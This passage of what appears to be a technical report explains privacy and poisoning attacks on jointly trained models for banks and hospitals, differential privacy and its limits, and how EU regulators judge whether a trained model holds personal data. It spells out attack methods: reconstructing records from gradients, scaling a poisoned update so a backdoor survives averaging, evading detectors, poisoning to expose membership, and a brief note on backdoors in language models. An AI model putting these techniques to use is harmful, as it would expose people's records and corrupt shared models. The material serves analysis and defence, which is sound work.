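In a simpler version, each bank takes one training step on one batch of records and sends the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change with each parameter. Most reconstruction attacks target this version because a gradient from one small batch combines the fewest records.

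### How an update reveals a record

In a common neural network design, each unit in the first layer multiplies each field of a record by a parameter, adds the products and a constant together, and passes the sum on only if it is positive. When only one record activates a unit, the gradient for each parameter equals the matching field times some number c, and the gradient for the constant is c, so dividing the first gradient by the second gives the field.

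Suppose a payment has a scaled amount of 0.8, a 1 for "new payee" and a scaled customer age of 0.3, and c is −0.5. The bank sends gradients of −0.40, −0.50 and −0.15 for the parameters and −0.50 for the constant. The coordinator divides each of the first three gradients by the last and recovers the exact record of 0.8, 1 and 0.3.

If several records activate the same unit, the division returns a mixture of them. Vero and colleagues therefore used a method that searches for rows that would explain the whole gradient:

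1. The attacker fills a table with random values, with one row for each record in the batch, and computes the gradient that these rows would produce.
2. The attacker adjusts the rows to bring this gradient closer to the real one, 1,500 times over. For columns that hold categories, the attacker adjusts a probability for each category, since a category itself can't change by a small amount.
3. The attacker repeats the search from different random starts, matches up the rows and takes the median for each field.
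4. The attacker trusts the fields on which the searches agree.

The fourth step matters because an incorrectly reconstructed table row looks as plausible as a correct one, whereas anyone can see when a reconstructed photograph is only noise.

The attacker in this test was a coordinator who followed the rules and only studied what the clients sent. The table shows results for US census records when the attacker knew each record's correct label.

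| Records in the batch | Fields correct | Random guessing | Most trusted quarter: categories | Most trusted quarter: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.9% | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| 16 | 89.9% | 55.1% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| 32 | 79.3% | 58.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| 64 | 73.4% | 59.0% | 97.8% | 92.9% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 61.2% | 94.3% | 93.5% |

When the attacker also had to infer the labels, accuracy fell to 86.7% for batches of 8 but stayed at 71.4% for batches of 128. The attack also clearly beat earlier methods on three other datasets, including one of German credit applicants.

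The figures for trusted fields are the most worrying, but some of those fields may be easy to guess. For example, most people in the census data were born in the United States, so searches could agree on country of birth without revealing much. It would be fairer to compare the figures with guessing on the same fields.

Vero and colleagues also estimate that an attack on a federation of all US banks would affect at least 65 million people, a quarter of American adults. That figure does not follow from the experiment, because the attacker recovered a quarter of the fields, spread over many people's records, rather than the full records of a quarter of the people.

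### Reconstruction under realistic conditions

Banks that use federated averaging take many training steps before they send an update, which makes individual records harder to reconstruct. Vero and colleagues tested this with 32 records and up to 40 local steps, and the attack still recovered 73.7% of the fields, compared with 57.7% for guessing. Its accuracy fell as the model learned, from 79.1% in the first pass through the data to 64.5% in the fifteenth, but a coordinator could attack early. The attack did worse than guessing against logistic regression.

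A bank might train on hundreds of thousands of transactions between updates, far more than 32. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* that reconstruction becomes much harder as the number of local steps grows. In their tests, reconstruction worked only early in training, and simple measures such as rounding the shared numbers stopped it. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) consider reconstruction improbable for modern image models, even from a batch of one, in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. Most of them work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company. They leave open whether the result applies to tabular data.

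Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, recovered all 2,048 income records of one client exactly, in 11 rounds. In their attack, the coordinator sends the client altered parameters, chosen so that each record can be separated from the rest. The attack works only if the client uses these parameters without checking them and sends back a gradient computed on all its data at once. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that clients can detect such tampering with a statistical test before they start training, and that it therefore poses no serious threat to practical systems.

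*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that requires no tampering. The attacker uses division to recover any record that is the only one activating some unit, subtracts its effect from the gradient, and then looks for records that have become the only ones activating a unit. On smartphone sensor data, the attack recovered every record in a batch of 64, but only 47.5% of a batch of 128 and 11.5% of a batch of 256. It recovered unusual records first, so a bank's most unusual customers would probably be the most exposed.

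This attack works only on gradients from a single training step, and it was tested on a network that had not yet been trained. A small payment firm that sends a gradient for every batch is not safe from it, but a large bank that sends one update after training on a month of payments probably is fairly safe.

Hospital consortia face the same problem. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project to predict readmissions after heart failure. The project ended without an extension after the privacy regulator concluded that one healthcare provider might reconstruct another's patient data.

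### One dishonest bank

A participant can also send an update designed to do harm. In the two-bank example, suppose training is almost finished, the parameter stands at 0.50, and Bank A's update is zero. Someone who controls Bank B's system wants the value to be 0.10, so that payments to new payees look safer. An honest-sized update of −0.40 would count for only a quarter and move the parameter to 0.40. So the attacker divides by Bank B's share:

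update sent = (wanted value − current value) / share of the average = −0.40 / 0.25 = −1.60

The coordinator adds 0.25 × (−1.60) = −0.40, and the parameter becomes 0.10. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. The attacker trains a complete model with a backdoor, then enlarges the update so that averaging does not remove the backdoor.

"How to Backdoor Federated Learning" reports tests of the attack on an image classifier and on a model that suggests the next word in a sentence. One participant, selected for one round of training, could make the joint model give the wrong answer on every input that contained a trigger. The trigger could be something ordinary, such as a racing stripe on a car. In a fraud detector, it might be a certain combination of amount, time and payment reference. In the word model, which had 80,000 participants, 8 attackers were enough to make the trigger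 work half the time, compared with 400 if they only altered their training data.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic because it typically requires privileged access and precise control over the averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker controlled only a participant's training, not the averaging. Controlling a bank's training would probably take an insider or a successful hack. The attacker would then have to enlarge the update to offset the averaging, which is easier in a small consortium. With 13 equally weighted banks, the attacker would have to enlarge it by a factor of only 13.

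### Mislabelled transactions without a breach

A fraud ring may be able to corrupt a jointly trained model without access to any bank's computers. As in the earlier example, it could make undisputed payments in an odd pattern, which its own bank would record as legitimate. That bank's update would then lead the shared model to classify the pattern as legitimate at every other bank in the consortium, and the ring could use the pattern to steal from those banks' customers.

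According to *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), an attacker who changes labels does not need to know what data the other participants hold. But *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) reports, in its review of the field, the objection that averaging can dilute the effect.

*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested label changes and backdoors on a classifier of simple drawings. When three participants relabelled 64% of all the circles as doughnuts, the joint model mistook only 12.6% of new circles for doughnuts. When 2% of the circles were relabelled, the error rate was just 0.6%. A backdoor was more efficient, succeeding in 21.9% of tests with a trigger in 6.8% of the training images, while accuracy on ordinary drawings stayed above 97%.

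The fraud ring's payments are more like the backdoor. Honest participants had circles that contradicted the false labels, but no honest bank would have examples of a pattern that the ring had invented. Fraud is also rare, so a few hundred mislabelled payments could outnumber the correctly labelled examples of one type of fraud. Both points favour the attacker, but no sound experiment appears to have tested poisoning on fraud data from several banks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a re-evaluation of poisoning attacks cited by Valadi and colleagues, found that several did much less damage under realistic conditions than in earlier tests.

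### Secure aggregation also hides a poisoned update

Banks can use secure aggregation to let the coordinator see only the sum of their updates, not the individual ones. In the first round of the two-bank example, Bank A's contribution was +0.15 and Bank B's was −0.05. The banks agree on a secret random number, say 7.31. Bank A adds it to its contribution and sends 7.46, and Bank B subtracts it and sends −7.36. The coordinator adds the two and gets the correct total, +0.10, but learns nothing useful from either number.

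When only two banks train a model together, adding their contributions together doesn't hide either bank's contribution from the other. Bank A knows its own contribution and sees the new model, so it can work out Bank B's by subtraction. With 13 banks, each can calculate only the sum of the other 12 banks' contributions.

This masking also protects an attacker. A poisoned contribution of −0.40 would reach the coordinator as −7.71, which looks no more suspicious than −7.36. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the coordinator can't spot an abnormal update or trace it to a participant. Testing the joint model would reveal a general loss of accuracy, but not a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

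Good defences against poisoning usually require inspecting each participant's update separately. *Federated Art Chase* tested FLTrust, in which the coordinator computes its own update from a small set of trusted data and gives less weight to any participant whose update points in a different direction. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8%. An attacker who knows the defence may be able to evade it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues evaded several detectors by training the poisoned model to look normal as well as to carry out the attack.

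One compromise is to add random noise and limit how much any single bank can change the joint model, as in differential privacy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this only partly weakened their attack and also made the model less accurate.

Swift's design may offer another way to check updates for poisoning. Dave and Santhanagopalan describe a coordinator that runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that its operator cannot normally look into. Software there could check each update before averaging without showing it to anyone. But they present the hardware as a protection for the banks' data and do not describe any checks for poisoning.

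### Poisoning that exposes other banks' records

Poisoning can also serve to spy on other participants. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, explain the idea with a simple classifier that gives each case the majority label of the most similar training records. Suppose it uses the three most similar records, and Bank B wants to know whether Bank A's data include a certain payment labelled as fraud. Bank B adds three records of its own:

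- a copy of the payment labelled "fraud"
- a copy labelled "legitimate"
- a nearly identical payment labelled "legitimate"

If Bank A's record is in the data, the three records closest to the payment are that record and the two exact copies, and the model labels the payment "fraud" by two votes to one. If it isn't, the near-copy becomes the third record and the model labels the payment "legitimate". Bank B can therefore find out whether the record is in the data just by querying the finished model about the payment.

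The results are less clear-cut for neural networks, but the effect was still large. Adding eight poisoned images to a collection of small photographs let a membership inference attack find 59% of members, up from 7%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a language model, 64 poisoned sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230. An attacker who supplied half of the training data, as one of two equal partners might, could cut the error rate of membership inference by a factor of eight across all of the other partner's records.

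Secure aggregation does not prevent this attack, because the attacker never needs to see another bank's update. Encrypting the entire training process would not prevent it either, since each bank still chooses its own data. Differential privacy would limit the leak, because its guarantee also holds for poisoned datasets.

Tramèr and colleagues did not test on bank records or try to make their false records look natural. An auditor who could read Bank B's training data might easily notice two copies of one payment with opposite labels, but in a federated system the other banks and the coordinator cannot read that data.

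## Medical imaging models trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Developers achieve it by adding random noise while the model trains, which usually makes the model less accurate. The limit holds regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power.

*Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy models lose when trained with differential privacy on three medical image datasets. Under a strict privacy limit, a model that identifies skin lesions needing immediate treatment did little better than chance. Under an extremely loose limit, the model lost no measurable accuracy, and the noise added in training still stopped an attack that otherwise reconstructed nearly every training image. However, a limit that loose gives no guarantee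 against membership inference.

### The definition

A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the following holds for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible trained models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- **M** is the whole training procedure, including its random choices, so the same data can produce different models.
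- **D and D′** are identical except that one contains a record that the other lacks. Either of them may be the larger one.
- **S** can be any group of models, such as all those that give the correct diagnosis for a certain X-ray a probability above 90%.
- **Pr** is the probability that training produces a model in that group.
- **ε**, the privacy budget, sets how far the two probabilities may differ. The number e is about 2.718, so one probability can be at most 1.11 times the other at ε = 0.1, and at most 2.72 times at ε = 1 (plus δ).
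- **δ** is a small extra allowance, which researchers usually set no higher than one divided by the number of records.

The allowance, δ, is necessary because the noise usually follows a bell curve. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that such noise cannot meet the definition without δ, however large the budget. δ covers the rare outcomes far from the centre, where the heights of two overlapping bell curves differ by ever larger factors.

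### Clipping and noise, step by step

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 medical studies. The most widely used method was DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training that repeats five steps:

1. The program picks a random batch of records.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each record, whereas ordinary training needs only the average over the batch.
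3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length ‖g‖ exceeds a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to length C: clipped g = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every number in the total, divides by the batch size and updates the model. The developer chooses σ, and a larger σ gives more privacy.
5. It calculates how much of the privacy budget training has used so far, and stops when the budget runs out.

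Suppose a model has only two parameters, and C and σ are both 1. The man with the healthy X-ray from the earlier example has a gradient of (0.3, 0.4). Its length is 0.5, which is less than C, so clipping doesn't change it. The model fits the woman with the rare lung disease badly, so her gradient is (3, 4), with a length of 5. Clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The noise typically shifts each number by about 1, which is more than she adds to either, so the update reveals little about whether she was in the batch. But if the batch contains 1,000 patients like the man, their gradients add up to (300, 400). The noise barely changes that total, so the model can still learn what many patients have in common.

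Each training update uses up some of the privacy budget. Adding up the ε of every step is the simplest way to track this, but it greatly overstates the total. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the total calculated with tighter methods grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so after 10,000 steps it is about 100 times the ε of one step instead of 10,000 times. Once training ends, a hospital can answer any number of queries with the model without using more of the budget.

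### What a budget means for an attacker

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker has some rule for deciding from a trained model whether a patient's record was in its training data. Let S be all the models for which the rule gives the answer "in". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that training with the record produces a model in S. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that training without it does. Putting both into the definition gives:

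TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table shows the limit for an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1%, leaving out the tiny δ.

| Privacy budget (ε) | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no limit (the formula gives 2,981%) |

At ε = 1, the attacker does little better than guessing. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, a positive result from the attack raises the probability of membership from 1% to at most about 2.7%. At ε = 8, the formula does not rule out an attacker finding every member. Swapping D and D′ limits the share of members found to 99.97%, which is hardly more useful.

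A model trained at ε = 8 may be much safer than that value suggests. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) calculated the exact limit on how well an attack could identify members of the training set for a published method of training an image classifier. With 10% false positives, no attack could identify more than 61% of members, whereas the limit based on ε and δ alone was 99.95%, which implies an ε of about 7.5.

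They recommend reporting a different number, μ. Under this measure, the attacker is like someone who sees one value and must say which of two bell curves it came from, when the curves' centres are μ standard deviations apart. The 61% limit corresponds to a μ of about 1.56. At a 1% false positive rate, an attack on that classifier could find at most about 22% of members. This is real protection, but much weaker than at ε = 1.

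Even the exact limit assumes an attacker far more powerful than an outsider. Auditors have come close to it only when they could choose the entire training set, so an attack on a real hospital's model may fail at privacy budgets where the limit does not rule out success. Privacy budgets are also hard to compare when their δ values differ. Gomez and colleagues show that a model with ε = 8 and a very small δ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 and a larger δ.

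### Accuracy and reconstruction in medical images

The preprint *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained on three datasets of very different sizes. RadImageNet has over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 categories. HAM10000 has about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. MSD Liver has 131 CT scans, on which the model must outline the liver and any tumours.

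The first two columns of results give a score that is 0 for random guessing and 100% for perfect classification. The last two give the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one.

| Privacy budget (ε) | RadImageNet | Skin lesions | Liver outline | Tumour outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 15.6% | 42.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 37.5% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| 20 (RadImageNet: 32) | 70.0% | 42.8% | 79.1% | 5.6% |
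| 1 billion (RadImageNet: 1 trillion) | 70.8% | 52.0% | 91.2% | 29.7% |
| No differential privacy | 71.8% | 51.7% | 91.6% | 28.4% |

At ε = 1, the model trained on the largest dataset lost about a tenth of its score, while the tumour model failed completely. Training on a small dataset samples each record more often, so the program must add more noise to hide that record's influence.

The team then estimated an attacker's chance of reconstructing a training image under three sets of assumptions. In the worst case, the attacker already has the image and only needs to match it to the model. At ε = 8, the highest possible success rate was 0.04% for RadImageNet, 1.2% for the skin lesions and 18% for the liver scans. At the next privacy budget in the table, the limits were 13%, 22% and 74%.

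A slightly weaker attacker does not have the image but has a method that either rebuilds it perfectly or fails, and must decide which has happened. Assuming this weaker attacker lowers the limit for skin lesions at ε = 20 from 22% to under 1%.

The third attacker, which the team considered realistic, is a dishonest coordinator of federated learning who chooses the model's design and training settings. The attack divides one gradient by another, the same method that can recover a bank payment from an update. It rebuilt nearly every image when training did not use differential privacy, but none when it did, even at a privacy budget of a billion. The noise probably ruins the division because it changes both numbers. At a budget of a million billion, however, the attack rebuilt 39% of the liver images with an error of at most 10%.

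*Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* reports a similar result for chest X-rays at the more common privacy budget of ε = 10. The reconstructed images showed no visible part of the originals. A second model could not predict the patients' sex from the reconstructions, and its age estimates were off by about 19 years on average.

Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without differential privacy is negligent. The argument is strong for a hospital that shares model updates, since even a very loose privacy budget stops a known attack with almost no loss in model performance. But no mathematical bound guarantees this protection at such budgets, and the researchers warn that future attacks could be more effective.

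The team also thought membership inference had very little practical relevance, because the attacker must already have the patient's record. Two of its members, Kaissis and Rückert, later co-wrote the *Nature* audit in which such attacks identified some patients almost every time, and a privacy budget of a billion offers those patients no guarantee.

### Starting from a model that already reads X-rays

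Ziller and colleagues trained every model from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model needs smaller changes to the parameters, so the same noise does less harm. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) measured this on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. They fine-tuned one type of network from five starting points to detect four conditions and to recognise X-rays with no finding. The table shows average AUROCs.

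| Starting point | Fine-tuned without differential privacy | Fine-tuned at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.639 | 0.521 |
| Model trained on labelled everyday images | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Model trained on unlabelled everyday images | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| Model trained on other chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| The same, trained with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.772 |

Pretraining on chest X-rays instead of labelled everyday images reduced the loss from about 0.18 to 0.05. The comparison is somewhat biased towards X-ray pretraining, because the pretrained model had already learned to recognise the same five findings. A hospital looking for a new disease would gain less from this approach.

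The team also trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA. The total noise grows with the number of parameters trained, so training fewer parameters adds less noise. LoRA roughly halved the remaining loss on the two collections tested, from 0.055 to 0.025 on one and from 0.038 to 0.018 on the other.

But the best starting model could reveal the patients in its own training data, since differential privacy during fine-tuning protects only the new hospital's records. The starting model in the last row of the table avoids this problem because it was also trained with differential privacy, with a privacy budget of about 8. When fine-tuned at ε ≤ 1, it still beat both models trained on everyday images.

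### A language model trained privately from the start

Language models pose the same problem on a larger scale, because most of their training text is used in pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, at ε ≤ 2. Each update used about 518,000 passages, because a larger batch reduces the effect of the noise. Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips.

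The team tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether the next 50 tokens it produced matched the original text. They found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

Private training greatly reduced how much the model learned. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and 6% for GPT-2, released in 2019. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 52%, compared with 71% for the ordinary Gemma model and 51% for GPT-2. A hospital could fine-tune such a model privately on its notes and have a privacy guarantee for both pretraining and fine-tuning, but it would start from a model about as capable as those of five years earlier.

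The guarantee is also limited because it applies only to individual passages of 1,024 tokens. The training program could include the same document up to seven times, and it counted each copy as a separate passage. A fact that appears in many passages therefore has much weaker protection.

### One image or one patient

Medical data have the same weakness, because most guarantees cover a single record and many patients contribute several. If two datasets differ by k records, the definition has to be applied k times, once for each record, and the factors multiply:

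e^ε × e^ε × … (k times) = e^(k × ε)

If a model is trained at ε = 1 per image, a patient with ten chest X-rays in the dataset has a guarantee of only ε = 10, which raises the factor e^ε from 2.7 to about 22,000. The allowance δ also grows. In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' largest collection, from a hospital in Aachen, patients had an average of 3.6 X-rays each, which would give the average patient a factor of about 37 at the same per-image ε.

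To protect all of a patient's images together, the training program must pick patients instead of images for each batch, combine the gradients from each patient's images, and clip the total. A patient with ten X-rays then has no more influence on the model than a patient with one, but the model learns less from the extra nine.

De-identification can prevent developers from taking this step, which would give stronger protection, because they do not know which images belong to the same patient. One of the five chest X-ray collections has no patient identifiers, and neither Ziller and colleagues nor the public can match RadImageNet's images to patients.

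### Who loses the most accuracy

Clipping and noise reduce a model's accuracy most on unusual patients. For example, a scan from a woman with a rare lung disease produces a large gradient because the model has the most to learn from it, and clipping removes most of that gradient. If Feldman is right that accurate models have to memorise one-off cases, no differentially private method can avoid this loss of accuracy. Membership inference often exposes these same patients most.

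The evidence on larger groups is mixed. Only five of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed compared demographic groups, and several reports found that differential privacy widened the gaps between them. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared men with women, and also compared three age bands, and found that results were usually least accurate for patients aged 70 or over. The table shows how much AUROC fell at ε ≤ 1.

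| Starting point | Average loss | Loss for the group with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled everyday images | 0.178 | 0.177 |
| Unlabelled everyday images | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Other chest X-rays | 0.051 | 0.059 |

The extra loss was small or absent, and a better starting point for training helped the worst-served group more than anything else. But the groups were large. The study had no data on race and did not test rare diseases, where clipping is expected to do the most harm.

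A small gap between groups can also occur when a model performs badly for all of them. The model that started from random parameters had the smallest gap between age bands at ε ≤ 1, because it was close to guessing for everyone. A hospital should therefore check its worst-served group's score as well as the gap.

### Why hospitals and lenders seldom use it

Knolle told Physics World that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy. The most obvious reason is lost accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues found that models generally remained clinically useful at privacy budgets (ε) around 10 but often lost a lot of accuracy around 1, especially with small datasets. In one study of skin images, accuracy fell from 69% to 43% at ε = 3. Small datasets are normal in medicine. Ziller and colleagues note that most medical AI algorithms approved by the US Food and Drug Administration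 were trained on fewer than 1,000 samples. In the simulated warfarin trial, the budgets that kept patients' genetic data private also raised their risk of death or serious harm.

A hospital can measure how much accuracy a model loses when trained with differential privacy, but it rarely learns whether a model has leaked anything. Jebreel and colleagues argue that realistic attacks are too weak to justify that loss of accuracy.

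Choosing a privacy budget is also difficult. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* calls the choice a matter of policy, since tests can measure the risk and accuracy at each budget but cannot determine how much risk patients should accept. NIST says a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use, and has published guidelines for judging vendors' claims. Many medical studies omit δ or the privacy accounting method, so a hospital cannot easily copy their settings.

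There is little published evidence about lenders, but they face the same obstacles and probably also the problem of frequent retraining. A lender may retrain its credit model often because the economy and its customers change, and each new model trained on the same customers uses more of their privacy budget. If the ε values are simply added, twelve monthly models at ε = 1 use a total of ε = 12. Tighter accounting would give a lower total, but the lender would still have to decide when to stop using a customer's record.

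### False records

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training record, genuine or false, so it also limits the damage an attacker can do by adding a few false ones. Suppose training on clean data has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a model that misses a certain type of tumour. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, adding one false record can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000, and adding five can raise it to at most about 1.5%. With ten, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the damage.

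Most of the poisoning attacks in earlier experiments used far more records than that. The backdoor in language models took about 250 documents, and the attacks on the warfarin formula replaced several per cent of the data. The noise may still make attacks of that size harder, as it did in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests of federated learning, but differential privacy does not guarantee it.

A differential privacy guarantee for single records does little against a dishonest bank or hospital that contributes thousands of them. The developers would have to clip each institution's whole update, which would require more noise and reduce accuracy further. Clipping cannot distinguish false records from those of unusual patients, so a stricter limit on poisoners also reduces what the model can learn from people with rare diseases.

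## When European law treats a trained model as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A hospital's patient records are personal data. If a model trained on those records is also personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for keeping and using it, patients can make requests about what it contains, and a regulator may order the hospital to delete it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it.

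The European Data Protection Board brings together the national data protection authorities. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it is insignificant. Earlier that year, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that language models store no personal data.

### The questions and the test

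Ireland's authority requested the opinion in September 2024 because the national authorities had no common position. It asked four questions:

1. Is a model trained on personal data always anonymous, and if not, how can a developer show that it is?
2. How can a developer justify training a model on the basis of "legitimate interest", which does not require consent?
3. How can an organisation justify using the finished model on the same basis?
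4. If the training was unlawful, does that affect later use of the model?

The EDPB answered no to the first question. Some models provide personal data by design, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, and these are never anonymous. Other models may have absorbed personal data into their parameters, so authorities must judge each one separately. For a model to be anonymous, two things must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

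- the likelihood that someone with direct access to the model could extract that person's data
- the likelihood that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident

An authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from the model. Which means are reasonably likely depends on how unusual the training records are, who can get hold of the model, what else those people know, how much time and money they would need, and what technology can do. A model that only hospital staff can use may need to withstand fewer attacks than one that anyone can download, but authorities should also consider people who gain access that the developer did not intend. The EDPB does not say how low the probability of extraction must be to count as insignificant.

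### The argument that language models store no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that a language model's tokens and parameters do not point to a particular person or that person's property. A typical program splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns how likely each token is to follow others. It learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about anyone called Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice had treated exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they do point to a particular person or that person's property. Denmark's authority had taken a view similar to Hamburg's in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

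The weakness of this argument is that a file can contain a medical record even though its individual letters reveal nothing about anyone. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The commissioner replies that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key restores all of the training text, but a single recovered diagnosis is already personal data. Ronaghi and colleagues' family-practice model nearly always copied text from a patient's notes when given the details on that patient's appointment reminder.

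The commissioner also warns that an output may match the training data by coincidence. That warning fairly applies to the synthetic financial documents, where most of the apparent leak was probably guesswork. But coincidence cannot explain how a model could reproduce the random numbers that Carlini and colleagues planted.

The commissioner's strongest argument rests on a 2016 judgment, which the paper interprets to mean that a way of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. Attacks require expertise and access to the training data to check the results, and they may break German criminal law. The $200 cost of the attack on ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

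This could exclude some of the attacks that researchers worry about, such as one by a criminal who steals a patient's scan to test it against a hospital's model. The argument is weaker for a partner who types in the details from an appointment reminder, which takes little expertise. The means available to the developer count too, and the developer has the training data. A model can also disclose data by accident, without an attack.

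The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position, in which a model counts as personal data only if someone is reasonably likely, in a given application, to enter a prompt that would let them identify a person. This fits the evidence better than a general rule does, because the family-practice model revealed almost nothing to attackers who knew only public facts about a patient.

The two authorities also disagree about membership inference. The commissioner argues that it shows only that a record was probably used in training, not that the model stores it. The EDPB counts membership among the information that someone may infer from a model in realistic scenarios. If a model was trained only on cancer cases, the distinction hardly matters to a patient in the training data, because membership reveals the diagnosis.

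### What developers have to show

The EDPB expects developers to prove that a model is anonymous, and lists the kinds of evidence an authority may consider:

- **Design.** The developer left out unnecessary personal data, took steps against overfitting and used techniques such as differential privacy.
- **Audits.** Internal or external reviewers confirmed that the developer built the model as planned.
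- **Attack tests.** The developer tried membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction and other known attacks.
- **Documents.** The records include the ratio of training data to parameters, who tested the model, how they did it and what they found.

None of these is conclusive alone. For example, a filter that blocks names in a chatbot's answers does not stop someone who has downloaded the model. If the authority cannot confirm that the developer's measures were effective, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything.

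### Attack results as evidence

The test applies to every person in the training data, so an attack's average accuracy is poor evidence of whether a model passes. In the *Nature* audit, attacks identified a few patients almost every time, which could be enough for a model like those audited to fail.

The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is more useful. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) consider this measure consistent with both the GDPR's "reasonably likely" standard and 2025 guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office.

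Model inversion is harder to judge. The attack on the warfarin formula worked almost as well on people outside the training data, and the EDPB recommends testing for model inversion without saying how to treat such inferences. Its test concerns people whose data trained the model, so the more relevant figure is probably how much better an attack works on them than on other people.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. According to the EDPB, passing a test shows only that a model resists the attacks tested. For example, Lehman and colleagues' attack on a clinical language model largely failed in 2021, but a different attack on a larger one succeeded five years later.

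The number of people tested also matters. If an auditor attacks the records of 300 randomly chosen patients from a training set of 27,000 and recovers nothing, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 270 exposed patients. An auditor should therefore also test the patients whose records look most unusual.

Differential privacy gives stronger evidence because its limit applies to every attack, including future ones. But at a large privacy budget, such as ε = 8, the basic formula rules out almost nothing, so a developer would also need a tighter analysis or attack tests. The guarantee should also cover all of a patient's records together, because the legal test concerns people rather than single images.

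### Estimating the risk without shadow models

The Likelihood Ratio Attack requires training dozens of shadow models, which is impractical for a bank that retrains its model every month. Dodd and colleagues propose an estimate that uses only the model's losses on its training records and on held-out records, both of which the developer already has.

Some records are hard to predict unless the model has trained on them. They form a long tail of high losses among the held-out records, but most of that tail is missing among the training records because training has lowered their losses. The Likelihood Ratio Attack identifies these records best. The developer can therefore set a threshold that very few training losses exceed and measure the share of held-out losses above it. A large share suggests that the model is vulnerable.

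Across ten types of image classifier and four datasets, this predicted the attack's true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. Language models' losses had no such tail, and the AUROC of a simple loss-based attack was a better predictor for them, with a typical error of 1.8 points across five versions of GPT-2.

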